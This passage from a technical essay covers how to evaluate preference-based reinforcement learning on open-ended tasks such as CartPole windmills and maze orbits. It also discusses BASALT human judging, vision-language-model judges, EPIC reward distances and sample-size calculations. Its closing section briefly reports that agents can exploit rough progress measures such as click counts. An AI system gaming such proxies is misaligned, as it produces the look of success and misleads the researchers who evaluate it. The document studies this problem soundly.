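The change also stops episode length from leaking information. In standard CartPole, recordings last longest when the pole stays up, so a policy trained on a constant positive reward would learn some balancing without any labels.

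This requires a simulator that the designer can modify and whose physics still make sense after what used to count as failure. On a real machine, continuing to record after a failure may be expensive or dangerous. Some of the recorded steps are also of little use to a labeller, who cannot judge a cart that has left the screen.

Balancing requires stitching on a much smaller scale than the orbit does. A random controller pushes the cart left and right without regard to the pole, so it is unlikely to keep the pole upright for long. But when the pole starts to lean, some of the pushes will happen to correct the lean. A policy can learn to choose those pushes each time, and so keep the pole balanced for longer than it stays up in any recording. The fastest spins in the recordings limit how fast a policy can learn to spin the pole, because a cautious policy learner avoids states that the recordings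 don't contain.

The windmill task also shows why a behaviour needs an exact written definition. In the 2023 paper, the cart should stay near the middle of the track during the windmills, but Shin, Brown and Dragan mention only the pole's speed and direction on their project page. A policy that spins the pole rapidly while the cart drifts off the track succeeds by the project page's description but fails by the paper's. Two labellers following different descriptions could disagree about the same pair, and their disagreement would act as noise when a reward model is trained on both sets of labels.

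### Six participants teach an orbit

One of the researchers labelled the segments for the counter-clockwise orbit, so that orbit doesn't show whether the method works for people who didn't design it. The six participants who taught the ball to reach a goal in maze2d-medium therefore also taught it to orbit the open maze. Shin and colleagues report that all six succeeded and that their orbits looked nearly identical to the one learned from the researcher's labels.

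This is useful evidence, because an orbit is easy to recognise in a picture and six successes out of six are unlikely to come from lucky labels. However, the paper gives scores and label counts only for the goal task, so the orbits cannot be used to compare ways of choosing pairs. The result also shows only that participants could use comparisons to communicate a particular behaviour they had been asked to teach. It does not show how well the method would work if each person had a different and less definite idea of what the ball should do.

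### Random or purposeful recordings

Random recordings are easy to collect and do not favour any task, but they suit only simple systems. CartPole has four state variables and two actions, so random pushes soon cover most of the useful situations near the middle of the track. Random actions rarely make a body with many joints do anything useful. On halfcheetah-random, AWR hardly moved the robot forward even with the true reward. Every reward model could fail on an open-ended task built on such data, and those failures could not be used to judge the labels.

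Recordings of many purposeful tasks contain longer stretches of competent movement, but someone has to supply a controller that can perform those tasks. The choice of tasks also determines what a user can later teach. For instance, if all trips in a maze follow the shortest path, the recordings may rarely show the corridors needed for a detour.

With either kind of data, teaching opposite behaviours from the same recordings is a good way to check that the reward matters. For example, the two windmill tasks use random CartPole recordings, which contain clockwise and counter-clockwise spinning about equally often, and a policy that ignores its reward cannot succeed at both tasks. Clockwise and counter-clockwise orbits make a similar pair, as do the two early-termination tasks in DERAIL. The OPRL tasks include staying at the top of the maze but have no opposite task, though a designer could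 easily add one by asking for the bottom.

Two opposite tasks can be compared fairly only if the data cover both equally. If one task fails, the designer should check how well the recordings cover it before attributing the failure to the reward model.

### How long the segments should be

Each segment must be long enough to show whether the agent is doing the right thing. For the orbit, a short stretch along one side is enough, because it shows where the ball is and which way it is going. The digital 2 is harder to judge from a short segment, since the labeller sees a single stroke and has to remember where it belongs in the figure.

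Longer segments can make the problem worse with data like these. The ball changes destination at random, so a longer segment usually adds an unrelated trip rather than more of the wanted behaviour. Suppose that each trip goes clockwise or counter-clockwise around the centre with equal probability. A segment covering one trip always has a single direction, but a segment covering three trips has a single direction only one time in four. In the other cases, the labeller must weigh good parts against bad ones, and the reward model must infer which steps deserved the label from one label for the whole segment.

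Some behaviours cannot be judged from short segments. For example, a person may want the ball to visit all four corners equally often. Almost every short segment shows one corner or none, so comparing two of them does not reveal which is better. A reward based only on position and velocity also could not express this preference, which depends on which corners the ball has already visited. If someone could not recognise progress towards a behaviour from a few seconds of video, the task needs longer recordings with a clear purpose, a richer state, or both.

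### Availability and related tasks

In 2021, Shin and Brown promised to release the datasets for the constrained maze, the orbit and CartPole once a conference had accepted the paper. The 2023 paper repeats the promise in the same words, but also says that code is available in its supplement. The text of the project page by Shin and colleagues describes the three kinds of task but doesn't mention a dataset to download. Anyone who wants to use the tasks will probably have to rebuild at least part of them.

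The open-maze tasks are the easiest to rebuild, because their recordings come from D4RL and only the labels are missing. The constrained maze also uses existing recordings, but Shin and colleagues show the forbidden region in a picture, so its boundaries may differ slightly in a rebuilt version. CartPole requires new recordings from a modified simulator. Results from a rebuilt task are not directly comparable with the published ones, so a researcher should run OPRL again on the rebuilt task as a baseline.

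Later researchers have used OPRL as a baseline. Choi and colleagues did so on their Meta-World and DeepMind Control datasets, where every task has a true reward. The 2026 paper *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* also compared against OPRL. Its ExORL tasks, like the CartPole ones, use the same recordings for different behaviours, but a programmed reward defines each behaviour.

Such recordings could also support open-ended tasks. A designer could keep the walker data and ask people to teach a way of walking that the programmed reward does not describe, such as taking high steps or keeping the body low. The existing walker tasks could then be used to check the policy learner. If it cannot learn ordinary walking from these recordings with the true reward, a failure to learn high steps would not show that the preference labels were at fault.

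## Judging open-ended behaviour without a reward to score it

An open-ended task such as the orbit is harder to evaluate than one with a fixed reward, because there is no true reward to rank two policies or label pairs automatically, and nobody knows what a good score would be. Several behaviours may also be acceptable. One person may prefer a ball that hugs the outer wall, while another prefers a faster ball on a shorter path.

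### Counting how often the behaviour occurs

For CartPole, Shin and colleagues counted the steps on which the policy did what they wanted. A step counts as balancing if the pole is within 24 degrees of upright and the cart is in view. It counts as windmill behaviour if the cart is in view and the pole is turning in the right direction. The table gives average steps out of 200, with standard errors in brackets.

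| Behaviour | Random recordings | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 23.1 (0.4) | 111.4 (3.4) |
| Clockwise windmill | 71.4 (2.0) | 128.2 (0.1) |
| Counter-clockwise windmill | 72.1 (2.1) | 190.4 (1.4) |

The balance result is convincing evidence that the policy holds the pole up for part of the episode. A pole spinning at a constant speed would be within 24 degrees of upright for only about 27 steps, whereas the count under the policy was 111.

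The windmill counts are easier to inflate because they don't measure speed. A pole that swings back and forth turns clockwise half the time, so it would score about 100 if the cart stayed in view. The recordings score less because the cart often leaves the view. Their two windmill counts add up to 143.5, so the cart was visible on about 72 per cent of steps. A policy that learned only to keep the cart in view could therefore raise the clockwise count from 71 to about 100, which is half of the reported improvement. Counting complete turns would avoid this problem.

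The two windmills are mirror images, yet the learned policies differ by 62 steps. This difference could still be due to chance, because the small standard errors cover only repeated runs of a trained policy, not variation between training runs or sets of labels. Treating the windmills as two training runs on the same task gives a standard deviation of about 44 steps, although two runs give only a rough estimate. A 30-step improvement over OPRL on one windmill would therefore be weak evidence that a new method is better.

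Shin and colleagues compare the policies only with the recordings and do not report a policy trained on a constant reward, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from the labels. A researcher could add this control by overwriting every reward with the same number, as in the earlier screen, and training again. Since all episodes have the same length, the counts should stay close to those in the recordings. If the constant-reward policy balanced for 90 steps, little of the improvement could be attributed to the labels.

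A policy trained on a hand-written reward would show what the recordings and the policy learner allow. For balancing, the reward could be 1 on every step that meets the counting rule and 0 otherwise. For a windmill, it could be the speed of rotation in the wanted direction while the cart is in view. The learned policy's result can then go on a scale:

share recovered = (learned − constant) / (hand-written − constant).

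Suppose a policy trained with the constant reward balances for 25 steps, and one trained with the hand-written reward balances for 140. The learned policy's 111 steps are then 86 / 115, or 75 per cent, of the improvement from the constant reward to the hand-written one. If the hand-written reward led to only 115 steps, the share would be 96 per cent, and better labels could hardly help. The hand-written reward is not a strict upper limit, because a learned reward sometimes trains a better policy than the true one.

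Another control would help explain the 62-step gap. A researcher could reflect every state, action and label from the counter-clockwise experiment and train a clockwise windmill on the reflected data. Any remaining gap would have to come from chance in training.

### Watching the policy

Shin and colleagues judged the orbits by plotting the ball's path, and Christiano and colleagues relied on human observers to judge the backflip. Inspection takes little effort and catches failures that nobody thought to measure. For example, a program that counts rotations would record a success even if the robot rotated fully in the air and landed on its head.

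A plot can still fail to show the direction of travel, which is the most important part of the behaviour. Shin and colleagues mark the start of each path in green and the end in red. These marks show which way the ball went on a short path but not on a full orbit, because a ball that starts on the right and finishes at the top may have gone a quarter of the way round counter-clockwise or three quarters clockwise, plus any number of laps. A video would show the direction and any pauses.

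A reader who sees one good backflip cannot tell how many attempts failed. Researchers can show this by choosing the starting positions in advance and publishing every run. Even then, a few successes give only a rough estimate of the success rate. An agent that succeeds only 61 per cent of the time would still produce the six successful orbits in Shin and colleagues' user study about one time in 20.

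Nor can inspection easily rank two methods that both produce an orbit. For that, judges need to compare them directly.

### Human comparisons in BASALT

The MineRL BASALT competition used such comparisons to rank agents in the video game Minecraft. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) defined four tasks in plain language. An agent had to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen two animals beside a village house, or build a house in the style of its village. Shah and colleagues chose an open world partly because standard benchmarks can reveal the goal. They cite an experiment in which an agent trained with a constant reward earned about a third of the expert's return on Hopper.

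In each match, a judge watches two agents attempt the same task from the same starting point, and picks the better one or declares a draw. A rating system called TrueSkill uses these judgements to estimate each agent's skill and, unlike Elo, also tracks how uncertain each estimate is. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, with larger changes when the agents' skills are still uncertain. The organisers used the uncertainty to choose the most informative matches.

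To combine the four tasks, the organisers normalise each agent's rating:

normalised score = (rating − average rating) / max(standard deviation, 1).

The 1 matters when all agents perform similarly. Without it, if their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent 0.1 above average would score 1, the same as an agent with a real lead on another task.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first competition needed thousands of comparisons. The top three teams still finished close together, with average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the organisers thought a second evaluation might change their order. Scores also varied widely between tasks. The winning team, KAIROS, scored 2.81 on the waterfall task but averaged −0.05 on the other three, so the overall ranking was a poor guide for choosing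 an agent to find caves.

TrueSkill scores are meaningful only within the group of agents being compared. An agent can score 1 in a weak group and −1 in a strong one. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the second competition, which made its scores easier to interpret by including two human players and an agent that acts at random. The humans scored 2.43 and 2.17, the best team 0.73 and the random agent −1.35. A ranking of the teams alone would not have shown how far the best team was from human performance.

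Milani and colleagues recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The judges had to pass a quiz about Minecraft and explain each choice in writing. The organisers read the explanations, discarded 417 poor answers and kept 3,049 from 65 people. Of these, 37 per cent were draws, compared with 80 per cent the year before. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also changed how they recruited judges, so either or both could explain the drop.

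The competition reports do not include how often two judges agreed on the same pair of videos, which makes a narrow win hard to interpret. Suppose agent A wins 60 per cent of its matches against agent B. The two may be so similar that every judge picks A with probability 0.6 on every pair, in which case two judges would agree only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Or A may be obviously better from 60 per cent of the starting points and obviously worse from the rest, in which case judges would almost always agree. Showing some pairs to two judges would help distinguish a slight difference in overall quality from failures in particular situations.

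Asking judges specific questions can also help explain a result. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) includes judges' answers to questions such as whether the player made a waterfall and which player took the better picture. The best team's agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as the humans, but it chose worse locations and took worse pictures. A program that only detected waterfalls would have missed those differences. Milani and colleagues also suggest checking that the random agent does badly on every question except the one about harm, since it can avoid causing much damage by doing very little.

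The judging was expensive. The organisers spent $14,849, or about $4.87 per valid answer, and each answer took around five minutes. Judging an orbit should be quicker, because the judge needs only a short video of a ball in a maze and no expert knowledge.

*RoboArena* (2025) extends pairwise judging to real robots. Evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings but must compare two policies without knowing which is which. *RoboArena* ranked seven general-purpose policies using more than 600 of these comparisons, and reports that the ranking is more accurate than one from conventional centralised testing. Letting evaluators choose tasks suits robots meant to do many things. A benchmark for one behaviour should keep the blind comparison but fix the task and starting positions, so that variation in them does not add noise.

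### Using a model as the judge

A vision-language model could read a description of the orbit and compare two videos at little cost. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues recommend automated judging for quick feedback during development and human judges for the final evaluation. They released their comparisons partly so that others could build automated judges, but they did not measure how well any model agrees with people.

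A reward model can predict preferences accurately on some pairs without being useful for training. In the 2021 competition, the team NotYourRL trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip with over 80 per cent accuracy on all four tasks, but Shah and colleagues report that it did not visibly improve the agent. The team had run out of time to collect human labels, so it used a program that ranked any human clip above any of the agent's, the agent's clips above those of a random policy, and later clips above earlier ones. A model could do well on these pairs by recognising human-looking play, without learning the task.

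A test of an automated judge should therefore include many pairs in which the two behaviours are similar in quality, and report agreement on those pairs separately. It should also report how often two people agree on the same pairs. A judge that matches a person on 75 per cent of pairs is poor if two people agree on 95 per cent, but very good if they agree on 76 per cent.

A model that receives only a few still frames from a video can also mistake the direction of an orbit. Suppose the ball takes four seconds to complete a counter-clockwise lap and the model gets one frame every three seconds. The ball covers three quarters of a lap between frames, so each frame shows it a quarter of a lap *clockwise* from its last position, and the orbit would appear clockwise. More frames, or a trail behind the ball that fades with time, would prevent this mistake.

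Errors that favour neither method make real differences harder to detect. If people prefer method A in 60 per cent of pairs and the model reverses one answer in five at random, A wins only 56 per cent of the model's comparisons (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Detecting that smaller lead takes nearly three times as many comparisons. However, if the model consistently favours faster balls, for example, more comparisons only increase confidence in a wrong answer.

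### Measuring the distance between rewards

Another approach is to compare reward functions directly instead of judging behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that can be computed without training a policy. It ignores differences that leave the best policy unchanged. One of these is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for terms that depend on where it starts and ends.

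The calculation has two steps, which *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) sets out. The first converts each reward r to a standard form:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)].

The capitals S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. A constant reward c becomes c + γc − c − γc = 0, so adding a constant to a reward makes no difference. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and sets

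distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for rewards that match perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. It ignores where a reward's zero point lies, which suits rewards learned from preferences, except where episodes can end early.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* reports that the distance between a learned reward and the true reward predicts the return of a policy trained on the learned reward, even in new environments. An open-ended task has no true reward, so this distance can't be computed. Researchers could instead compare rewards learned from two people's labels, but a small distance would show only that the rewards are similar, and both could be wrong in the same way.

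A hand-written reference does not fully solve this. For the orbit, the reference could be the formula given earlier, x·vᵧ − y·vₓ, which grows with the ball's speed and its distance from the centre. Suppose a labeller cares only about direction, so the learned reward is 1 for counter-clockwise motion and −1 for clockwise motion. Both rewards favour a counter-clockwise orbit. But if the formula's values follow a bell curve around zero, the correlation between the two rewards is only 0.80 and the distance between them is 0.32. Ranking rewards by this distance would penalise the learned reward for not depending on speed, even though the labeller did not care about speed.

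A technical weakness of EPIC is that it draws the next state independently of the current one, so its averages can include jumps across the maze that the ball could never make. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is *sound*, which roughly means that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compare rewards when data cover few of the possible transitions, as offline recordings usually do. These distances can help diagnose a reward model on a fixed-reward task but cannot replace judging the final behaviour on an open-ended one.

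### A protocol for the orbit

A comparison of two methods should start with a description of the desired behaviour, which the researchers write before they see any results and give to both labellers and judges. For example: "The ball keeps travelling counter-clockwise around the maze, through all four corners, until the episode ends. It does not stop or turn back. Any speed is acceptable." The last sentence is there so that people don't reward speed for its own sake.

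**Counting program.** The simplest program would count steps on which the ball moves counter-clockwise, but a ball that rolled to and fro along one side would then score about half the maximum. It is better to number the corners 1 to 4 counter-clockwise and record each new corner that the ball reaches. A move to the next corner counts as +1, a move to the previous one as −1, and a move to the opposite one as 0. Then

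laps = total / 4.

If the ball visits corners 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3, it makes seven forward moves and one backward move, which gives (7 − 1) / 4 = 1.5 laps. A ball that circles in the middle of the maze or stands still scores 0. The researchers should test the program on artificial paths like these before using it.

Lap counts favour fast balls, which the definition does not. The researchers should therefore also report the share of runs in which the ball completes at least two laps without moving backward or pausing for long. Episodes should be long enough for a slow but steady ball to meet this standard.

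**Controls.** Each control uses the same recordings, policy learner and number of runs as the methods under test.

| Reward or labels used in training | Expected laps | If the result is different |
|---|---|---|
| The same constant at every step | About 0 | The recordings or the policy learner favour one direction |
| Labels replaced by coin tosses | About 0 on average | Fitting a reward model produces orbits even without information |
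| Labels that prefer clockwise motion | Negative | The policy ignores the reward, or the data favour one direction |
| Hand-written reward, x·vᵧ − y·vₓ | Many | The recordings or the policy learner cannot support an orbit |

The first of these applies the screen for uninformative rewards to a behaviour count instead of a return. If the hand-written reward fails, there is no point in asking people to judge the learned policies.

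**Blind judgements.** Judges who did not label the training data watch pairs of videos, one from each method, that start from the same position. A program hides the method names and randomly decides which video goes on the left. Judges can declare a tie and give a short reason for each answer. A second judge should also watch about one pair in ten, to measure agreement. A few extra pairs should show an orbit from the hand-written reward beside a ball that moves at random. A judge who gets several of these wrong is probably not paying attention.

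**Number of comparisons.** If two methods are equally good, each should win about half of the judgements that are not ties. Let p be the share that the better method would win in the long run. The number of judgements needed to detect its lead is roughly

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With p = 0.6, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194.

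| True preference | Judgements needed, without ties |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

One hundred judgements are too few to reliably detect a 60 per cent preference. Even if the better method won 60 of them, equally good methods would produce a result at least that lopsided 5.7 per cent of the time. If ties were as common as in the 2022 BASALT competition, the researchers would need about 310 pairs of videos to get 194 usable answers. By the same formula, *RoboArena*'s 600 comparisons, spread evenly over the 21 pairs of policies, would be enough to detect a preference of about 75 per cent within each pair. A rating system can do somewhat better because it also uses indirect evidence, such as A beating B and B beating C when comparing A with C.

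The calculation assumes that the judgements are independent. If all 194 compare one trained policy with another, they can show that one *policy* is better but not that its *method* is. Judgements of the same two policies tend to go the same way, and this reduces the amount of information they contain:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)c),

where m is the number of judgements for each pair of policies and c is the correlation between them. Suppose that c is 0.1. If each method trains 10 policies and judges compare each pair of policies 20 times, the 200 judgements are worth only 69 independent ones. With 40 policies per method and five judgements per pair, they are worth 143. Policies for a small maze are cheap to train, so it makes sense to spend the judges' time on many policies.

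The researchers should publish the lap counts beside the judges' preferences. If method A completes more laps but judges prefer B, the judges' written reasons and the videos should show why. Perhaps A's ball hits the walls. The researchers should then add a sentence about collisions to the definition and collect new judgements under it.

### Does a counting program make the orbit a fixed-reward task?

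One could object that a program that scores the orbit is just another true reward, so the task is not open-ended. The usual reply, that the learner never sees the program, is weak because the learner does not see the true reward on a fixed-reward task either.

The better reply is that the judges overrule the program when the two disagree. On a fixed-reward task, the true reward is right by definition, so a policy with a higher return is better even if it looks worse. For the orbit, success is defined by the written description and people's judgements, which the program only approximates. If judges reject a ball that scores many laps, the researchers must correct the program.

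The orbit cannot prove that learning from preferences is necessary, because anyone who can write a reliable lap counter, or the one-line reward x·vᵧ − y·vₓ, can get an orbit without preference labels. It is useful because researchers can check the answer. A scenic waterfall is closer to the cases where people need to express preferences, but checking it requires human judges every time.

Even if the program is hidden from the learner, researchers who tune their method until the lap count rises are optimising that count indirectly. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues count mouse clicks and movement keys as rough signs of progress, but warn against optimising such measures directly because agents can easily exploit them. Researchers can reduce the risk from indirect optimisation by tuning on one behaviour, such as the clockwise orbit, fixing all settings, and then collecting human judgements on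 a behaviour they did not use for tuning, such as the digital 2.
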